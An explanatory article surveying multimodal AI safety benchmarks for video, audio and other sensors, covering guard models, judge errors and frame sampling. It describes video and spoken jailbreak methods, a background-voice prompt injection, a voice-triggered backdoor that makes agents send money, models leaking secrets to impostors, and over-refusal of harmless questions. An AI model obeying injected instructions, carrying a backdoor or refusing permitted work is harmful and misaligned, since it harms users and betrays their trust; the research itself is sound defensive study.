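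In the results table, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8% of the silent videos and OmniGuard-7B caught 26%, though the paper's text reverses the two figures. But on SafeWatch, a set of unsafe and harmless videos, OmniGuard-7B had an F1 of 90.9 in its developers' tests and 85 in those of Wang and colleagues. Both sets of videos are meant to test video safety, but a guard that recognises a violent scene may still fail to read a sentence on a screen, and a single "video" score would hide this difference.

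### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five general models as guards, using 9,426 examples of text, images and sound. The table shows each score before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 80.3 → 87.1 | 34.5 → 96.8 | 12.2 → 61.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 36.3 → 80.5 | 53.0 → 95.7 | 51.1 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.0 → 87.4 | 94.8 → 96.8 | 72.4 → 55.7 |
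| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.5 → 87.2 | 94.0 → 95.0 | 88.6 → 76.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 47.6 → 79.8 | 99.3 → 98.5 | 95.3 → 64.7 |

All five models became better at detecting unsafe requests, especially jailbreaks. The researchers emphasise that two models lost reliability in exchange, Qwen3-Omni-30B by 12.4 points and MiniCPM-o-4.5 by 30.7. But the two models with the lowest initial reliability gained, and all five final reliability scores were between 56 and 76. The shared training data may have brought the models towards a similar level.

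Utility scores would not have shown the losses, because MiniCPM-o-4.5 still passed nearly all ordinary requests while its false alarms on silent recordings rose from 0% to 96%. Those recordings came from two audio test sets that had also supplied unsafe training examples, so the model may have learned to recognise the test sets' format. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-Omni-30B had the same training and flagged only 1% of the silent recordings.

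The models did more than memorise familiar attacks. MiniCPM-o-4.5's recall on MML, a set of encrypted requests inside images, rose from 0% to 94%, although the training data included nothing from MML.

OmniGuard was trained on a much larger set of more than 210,000 samples, each with a written explanation. Larger models wrote the explanations after receiving the correct label. Training on these explanations raised F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points on single-modality tests, compared with training on labels alone. Because OmniGuard learned from justifications written for verdicts already given, its own explanations may not show how it reached a verdict.

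### Errors in labels, judges and test media

Every score so far depends on the labels being right. Most of the datasets in *Omni-UBench* came with usable labels. For the rest, four language models voted on the category, and people corrected samples on which the models disagreed too much. When a picture or recording had no written description of its intent, the models received a machine-written caption or transcript. A transcript omits tone of voice, and a caption may omit the detail that makes a picture dangerous. If the models then labelled that picture safe, a guard that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong.

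Benchmarks that test whole assistants also need a judge to decide whether each answer is harmful. Pan and colleagues first used a single judge, but the version they presented in November 2026 uses five models as judges and draws its requests from five older test sets. The judges' majority verdict on harm matched the human annotators' verdict for 89.6% of 500 sampled answers. The researchers attributed most disagreements to borderline severity and cultural context. One of the five judges, Gemini-2.5-Flash, was also among the models tested.

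An automated judge can get the overall attack success rate nearly right while missing most of the successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers to text attacks. People labelled 48 of the answers (4.6%) as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 (5.6%), but only 13 of those were among the 48. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model attacked. It also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

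This problem especially affects the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, an attack that produces 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such attacks exploit judges' mistakes. Four automated judges were on average only slightly better than chance when checked against human labels across a range of attacks and models. The study covered only answers that another automated judge had called harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The judges would probably do better on a full set of answers, but the difficult cases determine an attack's success rate.

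Synthetic pictures and voices introduce errors of a different kind. In the newer version of Omni-SafetyBench, 80.6% of generated images and 73.5% of generated videos passed a first check that they showed the intended phrase. The researchers regenerated the failures and had people review those that failed again. For speech, they lowered the background noise until transcription software got every recording right. This ensures that each recording contains the request, but it also excludes the muffled speech that a phone might pick up in a busy street, so good results may not carry over to those conditions.

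### Right once and right every time

Most safety benchmarks present each item once, so a model that usually gets an item right looks the same as one that always does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The exam does not test safety, but its method would suit a benchmark that does.

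The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets $c$ of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

Suppose a model answers three variants perfectly and gets the fourth right on five of six tries. Its ordinary accuracy is about 96%, but the formula gives 5/15 for the fourth variant, so the family's strict score is 33%.

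GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% ordinary accuracy and 92.4% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one variant. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating the same question would therefore reveal only part of the problem, so a safety test should also vary the wording and the picture.

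Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. That share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but the leading models also did worse on those questions than on text-only ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

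Longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If the same holds for safety judgements, more reasoning may not help a model that cannot tell from an image whether a photographer is standing on a railway track or beside it.

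Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use. They also used Gemini to generate most of the images and to grade the answers. A second model reviewed the answers graded wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly acceptable, but this review could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

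The human comparison is also limited. People answered one question from each family, once, and were right 90.8% of the time, but nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

Some of the failures were refusals, although every question was harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries. Because one refusal makes a whole family count as failed, these refusals lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. Over-refusal that looks negligible in an average can therefore matter to someone who needs the model to work every time.

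## Video: content spread over time

A model receives a photo or a typed question in full, but it rarely receives every frame of a long video, because processing them all would take too much compute. The model can fail because it never receives the frames that matter, or because it receives them and evaluates them incorrectly.

### From clip to tokens

Most video models sample frames at regular intervals, often only 8, 16 or 32 per clip (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*). A vision encoder turns each frame into a grid of vectors, and many models then shrink the grid. Reducing it from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7, for example, keeps a quarter of the vectors and blurs small details. The language model receives the remaining vectors in time order. Omni-modal models usually encode the soundtrack without gaps, so a shout between two sampled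 frames can still reach the model.

Commercial services sample video more densely. Google's Gemini takes one frame per second by default, so a ten-minute clip yields 600 frames. Fora Soft, a software company, calculates that at high resolution these frames use 154,800 tokens, or 258 each, and the sound adds 19,200. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* page lists a default of 70 tokens per frame for one model, which would reduce the total for the frames to 42,000.

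### Ten minutes in a kitchen

A ten-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames. Whether a model receives any trace of a brief event depends on the event's length $d$, the number of sampled frames $k$ and the clip's length $L$. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, combine them in a coverage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{d\,k}{L}$$

If the event starts at a random moment, the probability that at least one frame falls within it is $\rho$ when $\rho$ is below 1, and 1 otherwise. The table applies this to the ten-minute clip, at 70 tokens per frame.

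| Frames sampled | Gap between frames | Share of all frames | Chance of catching a 4-second event | Chance of catching a half-second event | Picture tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5 s | 0.09% | 11% | 1% | 1,120 |
| 64 | 9.4 s | 0.36% | 43% | 5% | 4,480 |
| 600 | 1 s | 3.3% | 100% | 50% | 42,000 |
| 4,800 | 0.125 s | 27% | 100% | 100% | 336,000 |

Sparse sampling can cause false alarms as well as misses. Suppose the clip shows someone cooking and a food-safety assistant has to judge it. The cook cuts raw chicken from 1:45 to 2:00, scrubs the board with soap from 2:05 to 2:20, and chops salad on it from 2:25 to 3:10. With 16 frames, starting at 0:00, the assistant receives a frame of the chicken at 1:52 and the next of the salad at 2:30, so it warns of contamination. With 64 frames, one shows the scrubbing at 2:11, and the assistant no longer gives the warning.

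In practice, a model's judgement of a video can also change with the sampling rate. *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark for generated videos of laboratory procedures, had two models grade the same videos at 2, 4 and 8 frames per second. The average score given by GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 22.6 to 30.7 and then 35.2, while the average given by Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. The same three video generators led at every rate, so the ranking was more stable than the scores. The grades measured quality, but a safety check with a fixed pass mark would have the same problem.

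### Visible content that summaries leave out

In a 2025 study, Cao and colleagues added violent, criminal or pornographic footage to 200 ordinary videos and checked whether five open models mentioned it. On average, the models failed to mention the footage 97% of the time when it was a short inserted segment, 87% when it was a small picture in a corner, and 89% when it was a transparent layer over every frame. People could see it clearly in all three forms.

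Sampling can't explain the result for the transparent layer, because every sampled frame contained the footage. The researchers also compared one of the models with its own vision encoder at labelling videos harmful or harmless. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, but the encoder alone recognised many more of the harmful ones. At least in that model, the encoder captured some of the evidence, but that evidence had too little influence on the answer. All five were open models that newer ones have since surpassed.

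### When only the sequence is harmful

The inserted footage would be alarming in a single frame. Temporal harm is different: no frame is unsafe alone, but the sequence is. For frames $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a judge $f$ that returns 1 for unsafe,

$$f(x_t) = 0 \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 1.$$

A video can show something dangerous even when each moment in it looks harmless. For example, a cook might put raw chicken on a board and then put salad on the same board without scrubbing it in between. Each step is fine alone, but the chicken can contaminate the salad. The reverse order is harmless as long as the cook cooks the chicken. In other cases the order doesn't matter. If one parent gives a child a dose of medicine at the start of a clip and the other parent gives another dose near the end, the harm comes from the total amount.

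This is interaction-only harm across frames instead of modalities, so a filter that checks frames one at a time will miss it. A joint judge can do better, but for the chicken clip it must also track the order of the frames. If it treats them as an unordered set, it will give both versions of the clip the same verdict.

Temporal harm also fails the test for a new threat class, because a competent text model can recognise the danger from a written description of the clip, such as "he cut raw chicken on the board and then chopped salad on it without washing it". Harm that falls between sampled frames belongs to an existing class too, because a full description of the clip would include it. Catching that harm requires reading the whole clip, which takes far more computation than extracting the words from a photo.

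Many models have difficulty telling the order of events in a video. In a 2026 study, Cao and colleagues placed two short actions in a longer video and made a second version with the actions swapped. They then asked nine open models which action came first, while the user asserted an answer. When the sampled frames missed both actions, the two versions looked identical to the models, so none could tell a true claim from a false one. When the frames included both actions, only five of the nine models could tell the order, and four of those five still tended to accept a false claim.

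### Are models less safe with video than with images?

*Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2025) was the first large test of this question. It pairs each of 1,132 generated ten-second videos, covering 48 kinds of harm, with two questions. One states the harmful aim, and the other replaces the harmful phrase with a reference such as "the device shown in the video". Across 24 models, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time with the explicit question and 67.2% with the harmless-looking one. With the harmless-looking question, the rate ranged from 19.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 86.5% for MiniCPM-o-2.6.

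Most of this weakness has little to do with time. With the harmless-looking questions, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded 66.9% of the time with a single frame and 77.2% with 64. The larger part is the problem Omni-SafetyBench found with images, where moving the key phrase out of the typed instruction weakened refusal. The extra ten points may come from a clearer view of the object. That explains less well why the attack success rate for LLaVA-Video-72B on explicitly harmful questions rose from 52% to 72% with more frames, since the text already stated the aim.

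In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (June 2026), Kang, Sun and colleagues tried to find out which features of video matter. Their MCV SafetyBench takes 1,460 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and illustrates each with a video made of four different two-second clips. A second version of each video also shows the request as on-screen text, for a total of 2,920 videos. The models received four frames per second, so little of each video was missed between frames, and every video came with a jailbreak prompt.

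Attack success rose with the number of clips, but unevenly. When the request was typed, the average over eight open models rose from 56.7% with one clip to 64.6% with four. Success rose by 9 to 18 points on four of the models and by about 4 points or less on the other four. When the request appeared on screen, the average rose only from 67.2% to 70.3%. In a smaller test of commercial models with up to five clips, success against Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 34.3% to 41.3% with the request on screen, while success against GPT-5-mini fell from 26.2% to 23.3%.

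Further experiments varied the form of the input to four of the models. The request was always on screen, and the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames sent as separate images | 50.5 | 58.0 | 46.7 | 32.8 |
| Video of the written request, nothing moving | 67.5 | 72.7 | 64.9 | 39.5 |
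| One clip, played once | 69.0 | 72.4 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| One clip, played four times | 63.8 | 54.7 | 45.3 | 28.4 |
| Four different clips | 80.3 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 50.7 |

The first and last rows support the claim that video is riskier than images. The frames came from the same videos, but sending them as video raised attack success by 15 to 30 points in every model. Safety training on images seems to carry over poorly to video input.

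The evidence on movement is weaker. Kang and colleagues conclude that moving video is more dangerous than static video, but for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 the difference is less than half a point. The static version also lacks the harmful scenes, so the two versions differ in content as well as movement. Four different clips were more dangerous than one repeated clip in every model, but for three of the four models they were barely more dangerous than the same clip played once. Repetition appears to make these models safer, though the experiments don't show why.

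A broader benchmark, Trust-videoLLMs, ranks models on truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on its 30 tasks, using at most 64 frames per video. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first and second overall. Model size did not reliably predict rank, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL came ninth and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video came fifteenth.

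The models that lead its ranking for "temporal robustness", which measures how well a model copes when someone shuffles or removes frames, tend to be poor at understanding video. The rank correlation between temporal robustness and video understanding is about −0.7. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranks first in perception and 21st in temporal robustness, while Oryx-34B ranks 20th in perception and first in temporal robustness. This is probably because shuffling the frames can't disturb a model that ignores their order. A high rank in temporal robustness is therefore no evidence that a model could detect temporal harm.

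### Generating video from several inputs

Some models generate video with sound from any mix of text, images, audio and existing video. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, August 2026) tested all 11 combinations of these inputs with 11,024 attacks. In 1,450 of these attacks, each input is harmless on its own.

All four generators produced harmful videos. Attacks succeeded 91.7% of the time on LTX-2 and 34.0% on the commercial service Seedance 2.0, which refused about a third of the requests. MiniMax-H3 and daVinci-MagiHuman, tested on fewer combinations of input types, had success rates of 73.2% and 78.8%. Seedance's rate ranged from 5.5% for image, audio and video together to 65.9% for text, audio and video, so testing one combination would have been of little use in predicting the rate for another.

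Three human experts judged all 32,592 generated videos and found 76% harmful. Three AI judges, deciding by majority vote, found 49% harmful. The AI judges missed harm that came from sound and picture together, as well as harmful words and symbols within frames. Studies of video generators that rely on automated judges may therefore considerably understate the danger.

The researchers also tested whether guard models could stop the requests before generation. Guards that can't read every input did worst, and six of them caught between 9.7% and 59.6% of the attacks. The table compares the three guards that accept all four modalities. Its last column shows the share of 550 harmless requests that each guard flagged.

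| Guard | Two inputs | Three inputs | Four inputs | Temporal attacks | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 63.1% | 55.2% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 10.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | 73.9% | 61.7% | 61.2% | 52.1% | 24.0% |
| PerceptGuard | 84.3% | 91.9% | 95.9% | 91.7% | 8.5% |

The existing guards got worse as inputs were added, unlike those in *Omni-UBench*, where extra inputs often repeated the harmful phrase. A controlled experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that dilution is one cause. They surrounded each of 100 harmful inputs with one, two and then three harmless ones. Qwen3-Omni's recall fell from 79% to 60% and GuardReasoner-Omni's from 73% to 56%, although the harmful inputs stayed the same.

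PerceptGuard is the researchers' own model. During training, it scores the parts of some requests both separately and together. When harmless parts combine into a harmful request, the model is penalised unless it scores the whole higher than the parts. Its training data included new examples made with some of the benchmark's attack methods, which probably gave it an advantage. It flagged 42.5% of a harder set of harmless image-text pairs, chosen because one part looks alarming. The other five guards tested on that set flagged between 56% and 78%.

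PerceptGuard's results partly test whether temporal harm is a separate threat class. The benchmark's temporal attacks split an event into harmless fragments and spread them over the inputs. A version of PerceptGuard trained only on safety labels caught 82.5% of these attacks. Adding the penalties for harmful combinations raised this to 87.3%, so a defence designed for interaction-only harm also helped with temporal harm. The training data contained only 282 temporal examples, all in text, which suggests that much of what the guard learned carried over to other modalities.

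However, the harmless requests in the false-alarm test came from ordinary attacks with the harmful parts removed. None had the same fragments in a harmless order, so PerceptGuard may partly be reacting to fragmentation itself. Testing it on twin clips like those in *Caved or Convinced* would show whether it is.

### Live video

Each of these benchmarks supplies a finished clip. In a live stream, a guard has to decide at time $t$ using only the frames up to $t$, and the frame that shows a temporal harm may be the last one. When the cook puts raw chicken on the board, nothing is wrong yet. Most cooks will then wash the board, so a guard that warns at that point will raise mostly false alarms. A warning is first justified when the salad touches the unwashed board.

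Whether that is soon enough depends on the use. A broadcaster with a ten-second delay can still cut the scene, but a robot that acts on its own camera stream may already have caused harm. A warning to the cook is early enough if it comes before anyone eats.

A guard is also limited by its memory. If it keeps only the last 30 seconds of video, it will have lost the footage of the first dose of medicine by the time the second parent picks up the bottle. Keeping every frame takes a lot of memory, and a written log of events preserves only what seemed important when the guard wrote it.

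Frequent checks also multiply false alarms. A guard that checks a stream once a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless moments would raise an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour, and that error rate is much lower than any in the table above. Requiring two alarms in a row would add a second's delay and, if the errors were independent, reduce false alarms to about one in 280 hours. But neighbouring frames look alike, so an error on one will often recur on the next, and the real improvement would be smaller.

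Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict add further delay. PerceptGuard avoids this delay by learning from written explanations in training and returning a score in a single pass.

### What the defences cost

Sampling more frames may catch events that would otherwise be missed, but the benefit is uncertain. Going from one to eight frames per second multiplies the picture tokens for the ten-minute clip by eight, to 336,000. In *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a test with videos averaging 109 minutes, more frames lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy from 51.1% to 50.4% and raised Qwen3-VL-235B's from 38.1% to 40.6%. In *TempCloze* (2026), which has models identify the missing middle of a clip, every model tested did worse on one of the three measures with 20 frames than with 8, possibly because many similar frames distract from the decisive one. In Video-SafetyBench, some models complied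 with more harmful requests when they received more frames, but in MCV SafetyBench, doubling the frame rate made little difference.

Shifting the sampling times at random makes it harder to predict which frames a model will receive, but still leaves gaps between them. One random pass of 16 frames over a ten-minute clip has an 11% chance of catching a four-second event. Ten such passes would catch it about 68% of the time, whereas 160 evenly spaced frames would always catch it.

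Models can reduce processing by looking closely only at the parts of a video that seem worthwhile. Google offers a mode in which Gemini chooses which parts of a video to load and can re-examine a stretch at a higher frame rate. tbreak, a technology site, cites Google's figures of up to 88% better token efficiency and about 7% higher quality on long videos. For safety, the weak point is the first pass, because the model may not re-examine a stretch if neither the sampled frames nor the sound suggests a problem.

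Kang and colleagues propose checking a single random frame as an image before the model processes the video. The check uses the stronger safety training on images, and cut average attack success from 67.3% to 17.4%. But their videos show the written request throughout, so almost any frame would reveal it. One random frame from the ten-minute clip would fall within a four-second segment less than 1% of the time, and no single-frame check can detect temporal harm. The experiment also used only attacks, so it didn't measure how many harmless videos the filter would block.

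A warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, uses up no frames and adds almost no time. In Video-SafetyBench, it reduced attack success on InternVL2.5-78B by 17.2%, a smaller reduction than on any of the four image benchmarks in the same comparison.

For questions about order, Cao and colleagues propose a reversal test, in which the model answers once with the frames in their true order and once with them reversed. If the answer flips, it probably depends on the frames. If it stays the same, the model is giving a default guess, and the system samples more frames or declines to answer. For models that could read order, this method raised accuracy from near chance to between 92% and 100%. It at least doubles the processing, adds more when the system resamples, and leaves some clips without an answer. On a moderation service, a person would have to watch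 those clips.

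## Speech, sound and other sensors

Many voice assistants convert speech to text with one model and pass the transcript to another, so developers can reuse the filters they built for typed requests. But the transcript keeps little except the words. If an adult and a child both ask how to replace a ceiling light bulb, their transcripts are the same, and a filter that reads only transcripts has to treat them alike. For recordings $a_1$ and $a_2$, a transcriber $T$ and a filter $g$,

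$$T(a_1) = T(a_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(T(a_1)) = g(T(a_2)).$$

A better filter can't fix this, because transcription removes the difference before the filter runs. It also removes an angry tone, any sign of a listener in the background, and a second voice too faint for the transcriber to pick up.

### When only the sound signals a risk

*VoxSafeBench* found that refusal carries over fairly well from text to speech. It also tests requests whose words are harmless. It has 26,372 items across 22 tasks in English and Chinese, and 10,124 of them depend on the sound. A text model and a human reviewer checked that each of these 10,124 transcripts was harmless by itself. The researchers tested eight versions of speech models, then asked them directly about the sound, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult.

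The table shows results for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best overall score (47.1 out of 100). A response counts as adapted if it mentions the cue and then either warns the user or declines.

| Cue | People identify it | Model identifies it when asked | Model adapts to the sound | Model adapts when told in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 98.5% | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Angry speaker | 91.2% | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
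| Slurred speech | 98.0% | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Child in the background | 99.0% | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |

Gemini usually identifies a child's voice and has the knowledge to respond suitably, but it often answers as if the speaker were an adult. The gap is wider for Qwen3-Omni, which identifies 90.0% of child speakers but adapts to 0.5%. Every request included a reminder that the voice and background might matter, so the models would probably do worse without it. Most of the speech is synthetic, but when three adults recorded the same scripts for four of the tasks, average scores changed by at most 3.2 points.

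A child's voice does not meet the test for a new threat class, because existing text models respond well once the transcript includes "the speaker is a child". The case of anger is less clear. Gemini mostly fails to adapt even when told that the speaker is angry, but the best of three text models scored 88.8%.

Overlapping speech can also carry a prompt injection, a threat already familiar from text. In one task, a voice asks for something harmless while a second voice in the background gives an unsafe instruction. In 47% to 82% of the cases where a model obeyed the second voice, it had handled the same instruction safely when it was spoken alone.

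Protecting a secret can depend on recognising who is asking for it. When an impostor asked for a secret that someone else had shared, Gemini 3 Pro revealed it about 36% of the time. When asked to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, Gemini leaked 23.9% of them if the request was typed and 77.7% if it was spoken clearly. A transcript filter could help protect those credentials because they appear in the transcript.

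For the other cases, a guard needs a fuller description than a transcript provides. *AudioGuard* (2026) covers some of what is missing, with categories that include child speakers, more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, crashes and forced entry.

### Spoken jailbreaks

In most earlier audio benchmarks, the harmful content is in the words. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, turned 1,495 written jailbreaks into speech, using 118 synthetic voices with four English accents. Their benchmark, AJailBench, covers ten categories of harm. Attacks succeeded 94.5% of the time against SpeechGPT, the worst of the seven models tested, compared with 54.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 19.0% against GPT-4o.

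The researchers then altered the recordings, for example by changing the speed or adding noise, within limits that kept the meaning clear to people. The attack success rate rose on all five models in this second test, from 61.1% to 73.7% for Gemini and from 23.5% to 31.4% for GPT-4o. But this measure counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When answers were judged by whether they broke the usage policy, all five models did slightly better on the altered recordings, and GPT-4o's violations fell from 35.0% to 24.9%. The answers also became less relevant, so some of the extra "successes" are probably confused replies. The comparison is unreliable because the baseline success rates differ from those in the main results.

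A text filter applied to the transcript has a good chance of catching these attacks, because the words remain intelligible and harmful however the recording sounds. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) has a similar design, with explicit and implicit jailbreaks in original and edited recordings. *VoxSafeBench* compares itself with six other benchmarks, including AudioTrust, JALMBench and AHELM, and finds that none of them tests cases where the words and the sound call for different responses.

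### Models that listen while they speak

Older voice systems are half-duplex. They wait for the user to finish speaking before they answer, so a guard can check the whole request first. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two such models, released in July as ChatGPT's default voice models for paid and free users.

Full-duplex models process sound in very short chunks. *D2* (2026) describes one that can use chunks of 80 to 100 milliseconds. At 150 words a minute, 100 milliseconds of speech contains a quarter of a word. The model decides after each chunk whether to speak, often long before the request is complete. After "How do I get rid of", for example, the request could still be about a stain or a body.

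Suppose a guard takes half a second to reach a verdict. If the reply waits for it, the pause is about three times the 160 milliseconds that *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives as the theoretical delay of Moshi, an early full-duplex model. If the reply doesn't wait, the user hears a word or two before the verdict, and speech can't be withdrawn the way a chat window can delete a bad answer. Holding back a full 12-word sentence would delay the reply by almost five seconds, which defeats the purpose of a live model.

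Developers can still limit the damage from harmful answers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor sessions in its Realtime API, a service for building voice applications, and can halt some conversations. The user may already have heard part of the answer by then.

In 2024, OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, that interruptions, echoes and background noise made GPT-4o less safe. *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) tested four open full-duplex models by playing a fixed spoken phrase at different moments after a harmful request. On one model, PersonaPlex, harmful responses rose from 6.5% to 40.3% when the phrase came a second after the request. They also rose to 31.2% when it came after the answer had ended, so the phrase mattered more than its timing. On another model, BayLing-Duplex, early interruptions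 lowered the rate, possibly by cutting answers short.

Actions are easier to protect than speech, because a system can usually delay them. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a model that can delegate actions to other models and tools. If a user says "order the adult tablets, no, sorry, the children's ones", a system that acts before the correction would order the wrong medicine. Xu and colleagues recommend deciding separately whether the speaker has stopped and whether the system has enough information to act. A voice model could then reply without delay but hold every purchase until a slower check has finished.

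### A voice that triggers a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model during training, that a chosen trigger switches on. In most audio backdoors, the attacker has to get a special sound into the recording. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a particular person's ordinary voice can be the trigger. The attacker needs recordings of that person and access to the model's training, but doesn't need access to anything the person says later.

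The researchers first trained a model to distinguish speakers better, then added a backdoor by training it to give incorrect output for one of them. Two minutes of real recordings were enough when combined with cloned speech. In the simplest test, the model had to replace everything the target said with a fixed sentence. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, this worked on 90.2% of new recordings with the speech recogniser Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet, another recogniser. At most 1.7% of clips from other speakers triggered the backdoor.

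Those are the best results, however. With four other actors as targets, Whisper's rate was between 50% and 68%. Two Qwen2.5-Omni models were less selective: they produced the fixed sentence on 19% and 26% of the clips in one ordinary speech collection, often enough that a user would soon notice.

A subtler version added or removed a "not", so that "she isn't allergic" could become "she is allergic". It worked on 35.0% of the clips where such an edit was possible. In the most serious version, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's words, and an AI agent then acted on the transcript in a simulated bank. Whisper inserted the request 93.2% of the time. Given such a transcript, the agents made the transfer in 47.9% (Claude Haiku) to 82.3% (Claude Opus) of cases. Multiplying the two steps gives a transfer for roughly 45% to 77% of the target's recordings. (The paper's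 abstract gives somewhat different figures for both steps.)

The agents received the request as the user's own words, so they had little basis for treating it as suspect. Having the user confirm on a screen would be safer than having them confirm aloud, which might not help because the spoken reply would pass through the same compromised model.

Further training on clean speech was the most effective defence for Whisper. It cut the backdoor's success rate for two of the targets from 55% and 66% to 2.3% or less. It was less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, where one clean dataset reduced the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription worked well until the researchers included disguised voices in the attacker's training data, which restored success rates of 53% to 99%. A second, unrelated model could also transcribe the recording so that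 the two transcripts can be compared, though the paper doesn't test this. An added bank transfer would stand out, but a missing "not" might look like an ordinary transcription error.

This attack seems to be an old class of threat, a backdoor, with a trigger that input filters can't detect. The harm is in the model rather than the recording, and retraining works against it as it does against some other backdoors. The test for a new threat class still makes it look new, because a full description of the recording would say who is speaking and what they said, and no text filter would find anything wrong with that.

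### Sensors people can't read directly

A person can listen to a suspicious recording, but readings from other sensors mean little to most people. The table gives an example of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) for each of these other sensors.

| Sensor | What it measures | Example of a model that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Distance, from reflected laser pulses | LiDAR-LLM |
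| Radar | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Waymo's driving model |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Meta's ImageBind |
| Touch sensor | Pressure, or the deformation of a soft pad | Octopi |
| Joint sensor | The angles of a robot's joints | Physical Intelligence's π0 |
| Heart monitor | Voltages from the heart | ECG-FM |
| Brain recording | Voltages at the scalp | LaBraM |

None of the safety benchmarks described so far includes readings from these sensors. The survey of attacks by Jain and colleagues mostly covers images and video. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on robots and similar systems, and 61 of defences. Attacks on perception are among the most common. The category that includes a robot's sense of its own joints has more defences than direct attacks, and researchers have no agreed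 threat model for it.

This account relies on those surveys, not on a search of the specialist literature on each sensor, which may well include dedicated safety tests. It therefore doesn't show whether anyone has run such tests on the models in the table, or which models failed them.

The test for a new threat class is also harder to apply. "The hob is at 200 degrees" describes a thermal image well enough for a text model to identify the danger. But few people could describe a brain recording in enough detail, and if software writes the description, the test depends on whether the software detected the relevant feature.

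### Who labels an unsafe radar trace?

People can look at a violent image and agree that it is violent, which gives developers labels for training and testing guards. Suppose instead that a car's radar shows a stationary object 40 metres ahead, which the car is approaching at 20 metres per second. With speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$, the car needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop, ignoring reaction time. On a dry road, braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres. On an icy road, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. The radar gives the same distance and speed in both cases, so even a perfect expert couldn't label the trace safe or unsafe without knowing the state of the road and what the car does next.

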